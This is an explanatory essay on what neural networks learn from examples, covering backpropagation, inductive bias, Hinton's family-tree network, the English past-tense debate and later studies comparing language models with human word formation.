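# What neural networks learn from examples, and why it is hard to interpret and extend

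## Learning from examples, writing rules, and inductive bias

An artificial neural network is a computer program built from many simple units joined by weighted connections. Its designers train it on examples instead of writing down how to do the task. The training procedure feeds in examples, compares the outputs with the correct answers and shifts the weights slightly, repeating this until the outputs match. Such programs are also called connectionist systems, and connectionism is the movement in cognitive science that uses them as models of the mind. Networks now translate between languages, recognise faces, beat the best human players at Go and write software. The older approach, symbolic AI, applies explicit rules, usually written by people, to explicit symbols.

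A neural network that performs well may have learned the general rule behind its examples, or a looser regularity that gives the same answers in every case tried so far. Its weights are long lists of numbers, and it is hard to tell from them which it has learned. An engineer who cannot tell will also struggle to predict when the network will fail, or to find what to change when it does. The argument over how much this matters draws on a much older philosophical argument about association.

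### Association

British empiricists of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, including John Locke and David Hume, held that knowledge begins with experience. They explained part of how experience turns into thought through the association of ideas. Someone who has often seen smoke together with fire, for example, will think of fire on seeing smoke, without any reasoning. Hume traced even the belief in causes to this habit of expectation. In modern use, an association is a learned link by which one thing predicts another, without implying that one causes the other. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but holding its needle still would not prevent the storm.

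Twentieth-century psychologists studied this idea in the laboratory. *The New Associationism* (Rothschild, 2026) describes the two forms of learning they investigated. In classical conditioning, an animal learns a regularity between events, as when Pavlov's dog comes to expect food at the sound of a bell. In operant conditioning, the consequences of an action make the animal more or less likely to repeat it. In 1972, Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed an equation for classical conditioning, in which the strength of the association changes on each trial in proportion to the gap between the expected outcome and the actual one. The association therefore stops getting stronger once the dog fully expects the food.

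### How a network learns

A network's units usually come in layers. Input units take their values from outside, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and output units give the answer. Hidden units lie between them, and nobody specifies what values they should take. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* explains, all the units compute much the same simple function, so trained networks with the same layout differ only in their weights.

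Each unit multiplies every incoming value by the weight of its connection, adds the products, and maps the total into a fixed range. A common choice in the 1980s was the function 1/(1 + e^−x), which turns any total x into a number between 0 and 1. Suppose three units feed a fourth, with values 1, 0 and 1 and weights 2, −1 and −0.5. The total is 1.5, and the output is about 0.82.

Now suppose the correct answer was 1. The output is too low by 0.18. The training procedure calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the error (here, half the squared difference), then moves each weight a small step in the direction that reduces it. With a step size of 1, the first weight rises from 2 to 2.027 and the third from −0.5 to −0.473. The second does not change, because the unit behind it had the value 0 and contributed nothing to the output. With the new weights, the same example gives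 an output of about 0.826. Training consists of a very large number of these tiny gains, spread over all the examples at once.

Hidden units are harder to train than output units because the examples don't specify what their values should be. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) described a way to train them. The procedure computes the errors at the output units and passes them backwards through the connections. The more strongly a hidden unit is connected to an output, the more of that output's error it receives. These errors determine a correction for every weight. Adjusting weights in small steps that reduce the error is called gradient descent, which statisticians also use for much simpler models. Backpropagation makes gradient descent practical for networks with many layers.

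Training starts from random weights and can take hundreds of thousands of rounds of adjustment, according to the Stanford entry. The real test is how well the trained network handles inputs that were not among the examples.

Rescorla pointed out, in a passage Rothschild quotes, that the error-correction rule of simple networks is virtually identical to the one he and Wagner had proposed for conditioning in animals. "A set of associations between inputs and outputs" is a fair description of a network without hidden units. The description is more doubtful for a network with hidden layers, because the links no longer run between things that anyone has named.

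### Written rules, and where they ran out

The expert system, which Edward Feigenbaum's group at Stanford developed from the mid-1960s, was the clearest commercial form of symbolic AI. Luger (2025), in *Current AI*, gives a toy example for car repair with four rules. Under one rule, the spark plugs are at fault if the engine is getting gas and will turn over. Under another, the engine is getting gas if there is gas in the tank and in the carburettor. The program starts from a possible diagnosis, works backwards to the facts that would establish it, and asks the user for any fact that no rule supplies. The user can reply "why" to see the rule the program is currently trying to satisfy, or ask how it reached a conclusion to see the chain of rules and answers that led there.

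Luger, a computer scientist who has worked on symbolic systems for decades, sees two advantages in this design. People can follow the reasoning, and they can repair the system by replacing a bad rule with a better one, since the rules are treated as independent of each other. Even in his small example, they are only partly independent. The spark-plug rule relies on the conclusion of the fuel rule, so changing the fuel rule alters what the program concludes about spark plugs, though a mechanic could trace that dependence on paper.

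The method assumes that someone can state the rules. A mechanic can explain how to rule out an empty tank, but nobody can explain how to recognise a friend's face from several thousand brightness values or pick words out of a stream of sound, although nearly everyone can do both. In the 1940s the philosopher Gilbert Ryle distinguished knowing how to do something from knowing that something is the case. Expert systems were built for knowing-that, but most of the knowledge needed for vision and speech is knowing-how, and interviewing experts reveals little of it.

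Everyday concepts are similarly hard to capture in rules, even when people do offer definitions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of defining a tiger as a large black and orange feline, which wrongly excludes albino tigers. An extra clause can repair the definition, but the next exception will require another. Luger adds that any set of symbols leaves out part of the problem, and that a rule system has trouble when information is incomplete or when the world no longer matches what the programmer described.

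In 1987, Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg built NETtalk, a network that learned to read English aloud. They trained it on English text paired with a phonetic code for a speech synthesiser, instead of writing a list of pronunciation rules and exceptions. Early in training it produced noise, later something like babbling, and then sounds resembling English words. By the end it pronounced its training text fairly well, and new text nearly as well.

 

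Some programs that learn from examples produce results people can read. Luger also describes ID3, a symbolic program by J. Ross Quinlan that builds a decision tree from records. In Luger's example, ID3 received the income, debt, collateral and credit history of 14 credit applicants. It chose income as the most informative first question and classified everyone earning $15,000 or less as high risk. For the middle income group it checked credit history next, and it did not use collateral. However, someone had to supply these four meaningful attributes before ID3 could build the tree, and a photograph does not come with attributes like these.

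### Hinton's family trees

A network has to find its own columns, and a small experiment from 1986 shows one doing so. Geoffrey Hinton wanted to know how a network could store facts about people and relationships. The simplest scheme gives each concept its own unit. Hinton (1986) defines the alternative, a distributed representation, as one in which a pattern over many units represents each thing and each unit helps represent many things.

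*Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* (Hinton, 1986) centres on how distributed patterns can make a network generalise automatically. If two people have similar patterns, a weight change that stores a fact about one also affects the network's answers about the other. Random patterns lose this benefit. In earlier demonstrations, the experimenters did much of the work themselves by choosing suitably similar patterns by hand, whereas Hinton let the network find them.

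His data came from two family trees, one English and one Italian, with twelve people in each and the same shape. Twelve relationships, such as father, wife, aunt and nephew, connected the members. Each example gave a person and a relationship, and the correct output was everyone who fit. For Colin and "aunt", the correct output was both Margaret and Jennifer. The trees yielded 104 such examples. Each person and each relationship had its own input unit, so the input made Colin no more similar to his sister Charlotte than to an Italian grandfather. The network encoded the person in only six units and the relationship in another six before combining them.

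With six units for 24 people, the network could not reserve a unit for each. After training, one unit separated the English from the Italians, another encoded generation, and another encoded the branch of the family. This information was implicit in who was related to whom, but no input unit carried it. The features were useful because they support what Hinton calls micro-inferences. For example, if the first person is old and the relationship is "has husband", the answer is also old. A unit that encodes this regularity helps with many facts, and several such partial constraints can narrow 24 people down to one or two.

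Hinton kept four of the 104 questions out of training, and the network answered three or all four correctly, depending on the run. That is far above chance for a choice among 24 names, though four questions are a very small test. Fermat's Library's *Learning distributed representations of concepts*, an annotated edition of the paper, explains why direct associations between people would have worked against these answers. If the question about Colin's aunts was among the four, the correct value for Jennifer's output unit was 0 in every training example that starts with Colin, so a direct association from Colin to Jennifer would have learned to suppress the right answer. The network must have relied on links between features instead.

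The network also did not go through explicit steps of deduction. Notes on a later lecture by Hinton, *Lecture 4b*, stress that it produces the answer in one pass from input to output. It contained no rule stating that an aunt is a parent's sister or an uncle's wife, and its features were only good enough to produce the right names for these two families.

### Why every learner needs a bias

The training examples did not logically determine the answers to the four held-out questions, so something besides the examples must have favoured the right ones. The standard term for this is inductive bias, which the computer scientist Tom Mitchell introduced in 1980. It means whatever makes a learner prefer one generalisation over others that fit the same examples equally well. "Bias" is a neutral term here, and we can prove with a short counting argument that every learner needs it.

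Three yes/no inputs can occur in 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations. A function gives a yes or a no for each combination, so there are 2^8 = 256 possible functions. If a learner has seen the correct labels for five combinations, the other three can still have any labels, so 2^3 = 8 functions fit the examples. On each unseen combination, four of these functions give yes and four give no.

For instance, let the five known cases be the one with no yeses (label no), the three with a single yes (all labelled no), and yes-yes-no (label yes). Here are four of the eight functions that fit:

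| Function | no-yes-yes | yes-no-yes | yes-yes-yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First and second inputs are both yes | no | no | yes |
| First and second are yes, third is no | no | no | no |
| At least two inputs are yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Exactly two inputs are yes | yes | yes | no |

Most people would probably pick the function in the top or third row because they prefer simple descriptions, but that preference does not come from the five examples. Even with seven labelled cases, two functions remain, and they disagree about the eighth.

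The no-free-lunch theorem, best known in the form David Wolpert published in 1996, generalises the count. Every learning method has the same accuracy on unseen cases when averaged over all possible functions with equal weight. In the example this accuracy is 50 per cent, because half of the surviving functions match any answer the learner gives.

The theorem gives all functions equal weight, but in the real world some functions are far more likely than others. It therefore does not prove that a general-purpose learner is impossible, though people sometimes cite it as proof. A black-and-white image of 10 by 10 pixels has 2^100 possible versions, and nearly all functions that label them are noise, in which changing one pixel flips the label at random. The label "cat" does not behave this way. Where the world has structure, a learner whose bias suits that structure will do better than chance,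 and one bias may suit many real problems. The theorem only rules out doing better than chance from the examples alone, without such a bias.

### Where a network's bias comes from

Nobody writes down a network's bias as a list of assumptions, and it has at least four sources.

Architecture is the most visible source of inductive bias. A convolutional network processes every small patch of an image in the same way, so it doesn't have to learn what an edge looks like separately in each location. A built-in bias like this and more training examples can partly replace each other. From 2020 onwards, networks with much looser constraints have also learned to classify images with more training data, so Rothschild's view that this kind of structure is essential for learning to see is a little too strong.

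The coding of the input is another source of bias. Luger asks whether a network for spoken language should receive words or syllables, and the choice determines which inputs look alike before learning begins. Hinton used one unit per person to try to minimize this bias. The training procedure also introduces bias through the random starting weights, the step size, the order of the examples and when training stops. Many settings of the weights may fit the same data, and gradient descent reaches some of them more readily than others.

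The last source is earlier training, which has become very important with language models. Most language models are transformers, networks in which each position in a text can draw on information from other positions, in proportions computed anew for each text. They process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Pretraining is the long initial phase in which a model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning is further training of the pretrained model on a smaller, specific dataset. In-context learning is the ability to pick up a task from instructions or examples in the prompt, with no change to the weights. A pretrained model given the five labelled cases above has already learned from millions of documents, so it may well extend those cases differently from a network that starts from random weights.

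According to Schwartz, in *Review of “Knowing Our World”*, which discusses Luger's 2021 book, "inductive bias" usually means the assumptions a learning algorithm makes to get from a finite set of observations to a general model. Luger also applies the term to human perception, since every observer imposes their own concepts on what they perceive. On this view, people have no bias-free position from which to judge a machine's generalisations. Unlike the network, however, they can sometimes state their assumptions and argue about them.

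### What the critics claim, and the case against them

Critics of neural networks hold that these systems learn associations, and that the result is hard to interpret and extend. Ilievski (2024) writes that statistical learners are driven by correlations rather than causal inference, and that they excel at finding regularities in large, complex data but struggle to abstract and to generalise beyond the range of their training. *Inductive Models for Artificial Intelligence Systems are Insufficient without Good Explanations* (Habaraduwa, 2024) connects this criticism to Hume's problem that past observations may not predict future ones, and argues that a learner should provide explanations as well as predictions. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, warned that empirical methods might produce a kind of AI that its own designers would not understand, as *No Generalization without Understanding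 and Explanation* recounts in Communications of the ACM.

Luger's own judgement is more balanced. He grants that networks escape many limits of symbolic systems, because they work on relationships among the inputs and depend less on abstractions that a programmer chose beforehand. Choosing the inputs is still a problem. Networks also fall short of the expert system he describes, whose reasoning people can follow and whose parts they can replace.

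Rothschild takes the opposite side, arguing that deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, partly vindicates associationism. His evidence is how much one method has achieved. A language model learns to predict the next token. An image generator learns to predict the noise added to a picture, and can then produce a new picture by removing noise step by step. A game-playing program learns to predict how well a position will turn out. In each case the system makes a guess, receives a correction and adjusts its weights slightly, much as the associationists thought animals do. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn had objected in 1988 that mere sensitivity to frequencies would never produce the systematic rules that thought requires. Rothschild thinks the general argument that such mechanisms are too weak is close to collapse.

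He concedes that the successful systems depend on architectures that no associationist had imagined, and that their success does not show that people learn without inborn biases for things like number or space. He also acknowledges that general-purpose networks do not recover Newton's laws from observations of moving bodies unless someone adds special scaffolding.

His most useful distinction is between the slow process of training and what the trained network does afterwards. Purely associative training may still produce a system that does something more like reasoning. Critics often infer what a network can have learned from how it learns, but the family-tree network is a small counterexample, since plain error correction gave it features that no direct association between names could supply. The distinction also counts against the enthusiasts, because a powerful training method does not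 guarantee that a given network has found the general rule. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of attempts to explain the internal workings of networks, that designers specify how models learn but not what they learn. Finding out what a particular network has learned requires examining it.

A neural network can be easy to interpret but hard to extend, or the reverse. Hinton could interpret several of the hidden units in his family-tree network. He had drawn the trees himself, so he could easily recognise a unit for generation, which would have been harder with data whose structure nobody knew. But his network was hard to extend. Adding a third family would have required new input units and more training, which would have changed weights that the old answers depended on. For large pretrained language models, the situation is nearly reversed.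 Companies fine-tune them for new tasks every day, but nobody can fully explain what their weights encode.

Extending a system can mean adapting it to another task, but it can also mean the harder job of correcting one part and working out what else will change. A mechanic who learns that a written rule is wrong can do this by replacing the rule and tracing the consequences. In a distributed representation, the same weights store many facts. This sharing let Hinton's network answer questions it had not been trained on, but it also means that correcting one fact may alter others, and nobody can trace those effects by hand.

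## The English past tense

Most English verbs form their past tense by adding *-ed*. The verb's last sound determines whether the ending is pronounced as a t, as in *sacked*, a d, as in *sagged*, or an extra syllable, as in *patted*. In one standard database, 218 of the 4,253 verbs are irregular. A few of these, such as *go*, which becomes *went*, follow no pattern, but many belong to families that change in similar ways. *Sing* becomes *sang* and *ring* becomes *rang*, while *read*, *lead* and *breed* all shorten their vowel.

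A grammarian can describe the English past tense with one rule and a list of exceptions. The list gives the right answers, but it doesn't explain why *sang* resembles *rang*, or why an English speaker might form *splang* from an invented verb like *spling*. Researchers made their first detailed comparisons of learning by rule and learning by similarity using the past tense, because this one small task contains both a general pattern and these looser resemblances.

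Children's mistakes supplied much of the early evidence. At first, children use a handful of common past forms, mostly irregular, and get them right. Later they use many more verbs, most of them regular, and start to say *comed* or *camed* where they used to say *came*. Eventually the correct irregulars return. The stages overlap a good deal, and a child may use a correct form and both kinds of error in the same conversation. In 1958 the psychologist Jean Berko showed that children can also inflect words they have never heard. If she could get them to use the invented word *rick* as a verb, they tended to say *ricked*. Researchers have relied on invented words ever since, because nobody can have memorised their past tenses.

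Many linguists took *comed* and *ricked* as evidence that the child had learned a rule. In 1986, Rumelhart and McClelland offered a different explanation in *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs*. They compared language to a honeycomb. A rule can describe the honeycomb's regular structure, but the structure comes from the forces between balls of wax pressed together, and no part of the comb contains the rule. They built a network to show that the past tense could work the same way.

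### How the network coded and learned verbs

The network has a layer of input units for the verb's basic form (its stem), a layer of output units for its past tense, and no hidden units. Words vary in length, but the number of input units is fixed, so Rumelhart and McClelland split each word into overlapping triples of sounds. They called these Wickelphones, after the psychologist Wayne Wickelgren, who had proposed the idea. *Came* has three sounds and yields three triples: start-k-a, k-a-m and a-m-end. With 35 sounds there are 35³ = 42,875 possible triples, not counting those at the edges of words. That was too many units for the computers available, and units this specific would have made it hard to generalise from one verb to another.

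They therefore described each sound by a few properties, such as whether it is a vowel and whether the speaker makes it at the front or the back of the mouth. Each unit stands for a triple of properties, one for each sound in a sound triple. For example, one unit switches on whenever a vowel comes between two consonants that interrupt the flow of air through the mouth, as in both *came* and *get*. Each sound triple activates 16 units. Rumelhart and McClelland kept 460 units for the input and 460 for the output, which makes 460 × 460 = 211,600 connections. They also blurred the code by switching on many similar units for each word, so that learning about one verb would affect more of the others.

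Each output unit switches on with probability

p = 1/(1 + e^(−(net − θ)/T)),

where net is the total of the weights from its active inputs, θ is the unit's threshold and T sets how random the response is. If a unit is off and should be on, the training procedure adds 1 to the weight from every active input and lowers the threshold by 1. If the unit is on and should be off, it does the opposite.

### A rule and an exception in the same weights

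A network with 211,600 weights is hard to interpret, so Rumelhart and McClelland first demonstrated the idea on one with eight inputs and eight outputs. Each input pattern contains one number from 1 to 3, one from 4 to 6, and either 7 or 8, which gives 18 patterns. The "rule of 78" keeps the first two numbers and swaps 7 with 8, so 2-4-7 becomes 2-4-8. They also included an exception, 1-4-7, which stays the same.

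The network first trained on just the exception and one regular pattern, 20 times each. Each output unit was then right close to 90 per cent of the time, but the network had only learned two unrelated pairs. Next it trained on all 18 patterns. After ten rounds it was applying the regular swap of 7 and 8 to the exception too, which it had mostly got right before. After 40 it still got those two units wrong more than half the time, and after 500 it was nearly always right. The exception had been in the training data throughout, but in the second stage the regular patterns outnumbered it 17 to 1.

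A single set of weights can produce both the rule and the exception. Suppose, for illustration, that output unit 7 has a threshold of 0 and receives +60 from input 8, −60 from input 7, +40 each from inputs 1 and 4, and −20 each from inputs 2, 3, 5 and 6. These are not the weights the network found.

| Input | Total for output unit 7 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2-5-8 | −20 − 20 + 60 = +20 | on, as the rule requires |
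| 2-5-7 | −20 − 20 − 60 = −100 | off, as the rule requires |
| 1-5-7 | 40 − 20 − 60 = −40 | off, as the rule requires |
| 1-4-7 | 40 + 40 − 60 = +20 | on, the exception |

These weights give the right answer for all 18 patterns, although no single weight contains the rule or the exception. The exception also makes errors more likely on patterns similar to it. The pattern 1-5-7 shares both the 1 and the 7 with the exception, and its total is much closer to zero than that of 2-5-7, which shares only the 7. With T at 15, the value Rumelhart and McClelland used for the small network, unit 7 wrongly switches on about 6 per cent of the time for 1-5-7 and about 0.1 per cent of the time for 2-5-7.

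The full network learns verb families in the same way. Training on *sing* and *sang* strengthens the connections from the features of a final *-ing* to the features of a final *-ang*. *Ring* activates most of the same input features, so these connections push the output toward *rang*. They also push the output for an invented verb like *spling* toward *splang*.

### What the network got right

For the main experiment, Rumelhart and McClelland grouped 506 verbs by frequency. They trained the network for ten rounds on the ten most common verbs, eight of which are irregular. Then they added 410 less common verbs, 334 of them regular, and trained the network on all 420 for another 190 rounds. They kept the remaining 86 verbs for testing.

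The network handled the ten common verbs well until 410 new ones were added. From about round 11 to round 30, its response to the common irregulars was closer to forms like *gived* than to *gave*. It then recovered, and by the end it made almost no errors on the 420 verbs. The temporary decline resembles the dip in children's performance. The network also generalised early on. When first given the new verbs, it got 65 to 75 per cent of their output features right, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

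For these learning curves, Rumelhart and McClelland measured how well the network's output features matched each word on a short list of candidates, such as *gave*, *give*, *gived* and *gaved*, so the network did not have to produce a whole word by itself. When it had to construct past tenses for verbs it had not trained on, some of the results were strange, such as *membled* for *mail*.

### Pinker and Prince's objections

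The psychologist Steven Pinker and the linguist Alan Prince replied in 1988 with *On Language and Connectionism*, a critique of about 120 pages. They called the model a tour de force and praised it for making precise predictions that could turn out wrong. They objected to what they called eliminative connectionism, the view that networks make rules unnecessary in explanations of language. They accepted in principle that networks could be the hardware on which the mind runs its rules.

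Some objections concerned the input coding, which cannot represent some words at all. *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory* (Kirov and Cotterell, 2018) gives examples. In the Australian language Oykangand, *algal* means "straight" and *algalgal* means "ramrod straight". The code does not record how often a triple occurs, so both words have the same set of triples and the network cannot distinguish them. *Slit* and *silt* contain the same four sounds but share no triples, so the code treats them as less alike than they are. Neighbouring sounds often swap places as languages change (*bird* was once *brid*), which suggests that speakers do hear such words as similar. Pinker and Prince also objected that the network could learn rules that exist in no human language, such as saying every word backwards, because reversing each triple is no harder for it than copying it.

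They also rejected the network as an explanation of the dip, arguing that the experimenters' training schedule had created it. The share of regular verbs jumped from 20 per cent (2 of 10) to 80 per cent (336 of 420) at round 11, exactly when the errors began. Rumelhart and McClelland had admitted that the schedule exaggerated the change, but argued that children's vocabularies do grow explosively at some point. That defence is only partly convincing, because a vocabulary can grow quickly without suddenly becoming mostly regular. Kim Plunkett and Virginia Marchman later found, as Kirov and Cotterell describe, that children go back and forth between correct and incorrect forms of many irregular verbs, on a different timetable for each verb. This makes the sudden jump look even less realistic.

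*Membled*, the network's past tense of *mail*, illustrates a more basic failure. An English speaker who has never come across *mail* will say *mailed*, since the regular ending can go on any verb, however unusual it sounds. Someone who invents the verb *to out-Gorbachev* can put it in the past tense without knowing a similar verb. The network relied entirely on resemblances between verbs. Other researchers later tested it and found that it often failed to put regular endings on invented verbs.

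Pinker and Prince's last major complaint was that nothing in the network corresponds to a regular rule, or even to a word. The input contains only sounds, so *right* and *write* are represented identically, although their past tenses are *righted* and *wrote*. The choice between t and d in *sacked* and *sagged* follows the same principle as the choice between s and z in *cats* and *dogs*. A linguist would state that principle once for the whole language, but a network that only learns past tenses cannot connect them to plurals.

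They proposed instead that two mechanisms produce the past tense, an idea now known as the dual-route account. A rule adds *-ed* to any verb stem, and an associative memory stores the irregular forms. The memory links similar-sounding verbs, which explains the *sing* and *ring* family and the occasional *splang*. In the version Pinker developed later, retrieving an irregular form from memory blocks the rule, so a child says *comed* when *came* is not retrieved in time. The account still includes learning by similarity, but only for irregular verbs.

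This makes the two accounts testable, because a rule that applies to every verb in the same way should not depend on the verb's sound or meaning. According to McClelland and Patterson, a symbolic rule should appear suddenly and be insensitive to sound and meaning, whereas a network should learn gradually and be sensitive to both, and the observations favour the network on each point. McClelland was not a neutral judge, since he had designed the network. In 2003, Adam Albright and Bruce Hayes asked people for the past tenses of invented verbs, and found that a verb's sound affected how readily people gave it even the regular ending. They proposed a third explanation, that people use many overlapping rules of different strengths, so sensitivity to sound counts against a single uniform rule but does not show that people have no rules.

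### Better networks, tested against people

By 2018, networks could read and write sequences, so they no longer needed triples. Kirov and Cotterell used an encoder-decoder, a design from machine translation. One part of the network reads the stem sound by sound, and another writes the past tense sound by sound, using the input at each step. Every string has its own representation, so *algal* and *algalgal* no longer share one. *Slit* and *silt* consist of the same learned sound representations in a different order. The network also had to learn the properties of the sounds, which Rumelhart and McClelland had supplied by hand.

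Kirov and Cotterell had data on 4,039 verbs, 168 of them irregular, and set some of the verbs aside for testing. They reported nearly perfect accuracy on the verbs the network had trained on. When they trained one network on several verb endings at once, it also applied principles of pronunciation from one ending to another, which addresses part of the complaint about *cats* and *dogs*. They also claimed that the network's answers for invented verbs were closer to people's than those of Albright and Hayes's rule-based model.

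In *Are we there yet?*, Corkery, Matusevych and Goldwater (2019) checked these claims and confirmed the one about accuracy. On the full database of 4,253 verbs, their networks learned 99.9 per cent of the regular verbs and 93 per cent of the irregular ones. Some errors were unavoidable, because verbs like *right* and *write* sound the same but have different past tenses.

The match with people held up less well. Kirov and Cotterell, like Rumelhart and McClelland, had reported results from a single trained network. Corkery and colleagues trained 20 networks with different random starting weights, ten on each of two versions of the data. For each network, they measured how well its probabilities for the past tenses of invented verbs correlated with how often people produced those forms. A correlation of 1 would mean the two rankings were the same, and 0 would mean they were unrelated. Across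 the networks, the correlation ranged from 0.15 to 0.56 for regular forms and from 0.23 to 0.41 for irregular forms. Kirov and Cotterell's figures were near the top of these ranges.

People differ from one another too, so the researchers also trained 50 networks, treated each as one participant, and pooled their answers. The correlation was then 0.45 for regular forms but only 0.19 for irregular ones. The pooled networks followed the broad trends in people's answers but used too many irregular forms. For *chind*, people's favourite past tense was *chind* itself, while the networks' most common answer was *chound*. Albright and Hayes's older rule-based model fitted people best in six of eight comparisons, which covered two kinds of human data and two kinds of correlation.

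Training the networks for ten passes through the data instead of 100 made their answers on invented verbs more like people's, with average correlations of 0.47 for regular and 0.50 for irregular forms. But the shorter training also made them worse on real verbs. They got only 6.5 per cent of the irregular ones right, fewer than any adult English speaker would.

Corkery and colleagues also examined the networks' internal representations and found that they grouped verbs by their final sounds. The representations of individual sounds fell into three clusters matching the three pronunciations of *-ed*. The network was not given these classes in training, so it had learned a real regularity that a linguist would recognise. It was much less clear why it produced an irregular form for a particular verb. For example, it turned *stip* into *stup*, although the verbs nearest to *stip* in its internal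 representation were all regular.

### Invented adjectives and GPT-J

A language model learns about word endings only as a by-product of predicting text. In *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models*, Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2024) studied how GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, turns adjectives into nouns. They chose GPT-J because its training text is public, which let them fit simpler models to the same data. English mostly forms such nouns with *-ity* or *-ness*. Adjectives in *-able* strongly favour *-ity*, as in *availability*, and adjectives in *-ish* take *-ness*, as in *selfishness*. Adjectives in *-ive* and *-ous* vary.

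They compared GPT-J with two kinds of model. Albright and Hayes's model builds rules from the training words and applies the most reliable rule that fits. An exemplar model stores every example and has no rules. Its score for *-ness* is the total similarity between the new adjective and all the stored adjectives that take *-ness*, and it scores *-ity* the same way. Each model had a type version, which counts each distinct word once, and a token version, which counts each word as many times as it appears in the text.

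For the invented adjective *pepulative*, the rule-based model predicts *pepulativity* whether it counts types or tokens, because *-ity* after *-tive* is its most reliable applicable rule. The exemplar model uses similar words instead. Of the nouns formed from adjectives in *-lative*, 88 end in *-ity* and 27 in *-ness*, so the type version also predicts *-ity*. But one of the closest neighbours is *manipulative*, and the training text contains *manipulativeness* 1,544 times and *manipulativity* only 26 times. This neighbour supports both endings equally in the type version, but supports *-ness* about 59 times as strongly in the token version. Together with other neighbours like it, it changes the token version's prediction to *pepulativeness*, which GPT-J also favours.

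Hofmann and colleagues repeated the comparison with 50 invented adjectives of each class and averaged the results over 12 prompts. The table shows the proportion of cases in which each model matched GPT-J.

| Class | Rules, types | Rules, tokens | Exemplars, types | Exemplars, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *-able* | 0.893 | 0.893 | 0.893 | 0.893 |
| *-ish* | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.997 |
| *-ive* | 0.658 | 0.662 | 0.622 | 0.688 |
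| *-ous* | 0.657 | 0.613 | 0.610 | 0.703 |

All four models make the same predictions for the regular classes, so data from *-able* and *-ish* cannot distinguish a rule from a similarity calculation. In the varied classes, the token version of the exemplar model matches GPT-J best. Its lead is clear for *-ous*, but for *-ive* it is not statistically significantly better than the token version of the rule model. The type version of the exemplar model scores lowest in both classes, so similarity alone does not explain the result. The best match to GPT-J combines similarity with how often each word appears.

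Hofmann and colleagues used real words to test whether GPT-J might still use rules for the regular classes. They reasoned that if a rule produces *selfishness*, the model's preference for it over *selfishity* should not depend on how common the noun is. GPT-J was more confident about common nouns than rare ones in all ten classes they examined, and they concluded that it uses no rules for any of them. This conclusion goes somewhat further than the evidence allows, because a system that predicts text will give a higher probability to any word that was common in its training text, even if it also has a general procedure for new words. The frequency effect shows that GPT-J stores individual nouns, but it is weaker evidence of how the model forms new ones.

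The researchers also asked 22 native speakers to choose between the two nouns for each invented adjective. The exemplar model came closest to their choices when it counted types, agreeing with the majority on 76 per cent of the *-ive* words and 64 per cent of the *-ous* words. The figures were 63 and 50 per cent for GPT-J, and only 44 and 40 per cent for the larger GPT-4. Hofmann and colleagues think people disregard how often they have heard each word when they generalise, and that the language models do not. However, each adjective had only 11 raters, and they barely agreed with each other on these two classes. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, their agreement was 0.10 for *-ive* and 0.05 for *-ous*. A majority among people who disagree this much is a weak standard for judging models. GPT-J dates from 2021 and GPT-4 from 2023, so these figures may also not hold for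 newer models.

A separate comparison that did not depend on these raters supports the same conclusion. People find a rare word like *precancellation* familiar because they recognise its parts. Using existing ratings of 2,835 rare words, Hofmann and colleagues confirmed that people rated words with recognisable parts as more familiar than words without them. GPT-J, however, assigned slightly lower probabilities to the words with recognisable parts.

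### A Spanish pattern with no obvious reason

The Spanish verb *poner*, "to put", has two stems in the present tense, *pon-* and *pong-*:

| | Indicative | Subjunctive |
|---|---|---|
| I | pongo | ponga |
| you (singular) | pones | pongas |
| he or she | pone | ponga |
| we | ponemos | pongamos |
| you (plural) | ponéis | pongáis |
| they | ponen | pongan |

The *pong-* forms fill the whole subjunctive column and the "I" form of the indicative, making an L shape. Neither sound nor meaning explains why *pongo* shares a stem with the subjunctive forms. About 7 per cent of Spanish verbs follow this pattern.

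In *Character-aware Transformers Learn an Irregular Morphological Pattern Yet None Generalize Like Humans*, Kakolu Ramarao, Tang and Baer-Henney (2026) trained five small transformer designs on this pattern. Each network received two forms of a verb, with labels such as "first person singular indicative", and had to produce a third. The training set contained 232 verbs and the test set 66 others. In three of the designs, the position of a label in the input made no difference, which suits grammatical labels because their order carries no information.

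This inductive bias helped when L-shaped verbs were scarce. When they made up only 10 per cent of the training data, the three designs produced 68 to 70 per cent of all test forms correctly, compared with 59 and 53 per cent for the other two. Their pattern of correct stems also grouped the "I" form with the subjunctive, as the L shape requires. But the networks did not consistently treat the same verbs as regular. When the share of L-shaped verbs rose to 90 per cent, accuracy on the ordinary verbs fell to between 24 and 29 per cent in all five designs. The networks did badly on whichever class was rare, which recalls Pinker and Prince's complaint that nothing in a network corresponds to a default rule.

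The invented verbs came from a 2015 experiment by Andrew Nevins and colleagues with 107 Spanish speakers. The speakers used the expected stem 37 per cent of the time in the "I" form and 27 to 29 per cent in the subjunctive. The three better designs, trained with 10 per cent L-shaped verbs, showed nearly the reverse pattern, using it 79 to 88 per cent of the time in the subjunctive and 0 to 4 per cent in the "I" form. They had extended the stem across the subjunctive but not to the "I" form, such as *pongo*, which makes the pattern an L. The other two designs scored about the same in every form.

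All five designs had higher average scores than the speakers in this condition, so a single accuracy figure would have hidden the difference. The invented verbs also had consonant alternations that real Spanish verbs lack, such as *bus-* and *but-*. The networks may therefore have had trouble with the unfamiliar consonants rather than the L shape, as Kakolu Ramarao and colleagues acknowledge. The speakers extended the pattern only about a third of the time, and linguists still disagree about whether it exists in speakers' minds.

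### What a match with human answers can show

Looking back after 25 years, Seidenberg and Plaut (2012) thought it was unclear who had won the past-tense debate, though the network's central ideas had spread widely through the study of language. The technical objections have held up less well than the psychological ones. Sequence networks have solved the coding problems and learn the past tenses of real verbs almost perfectly. Learning by similarity captures verb families and the three pronunciations of *-ed*, and with a suitable design it can learn a pattern as arbitrary as the Spanish one. It is less reliable where people ignore resemblance or frequency, such as when they add a regular ending to a verb that sounds like no other.

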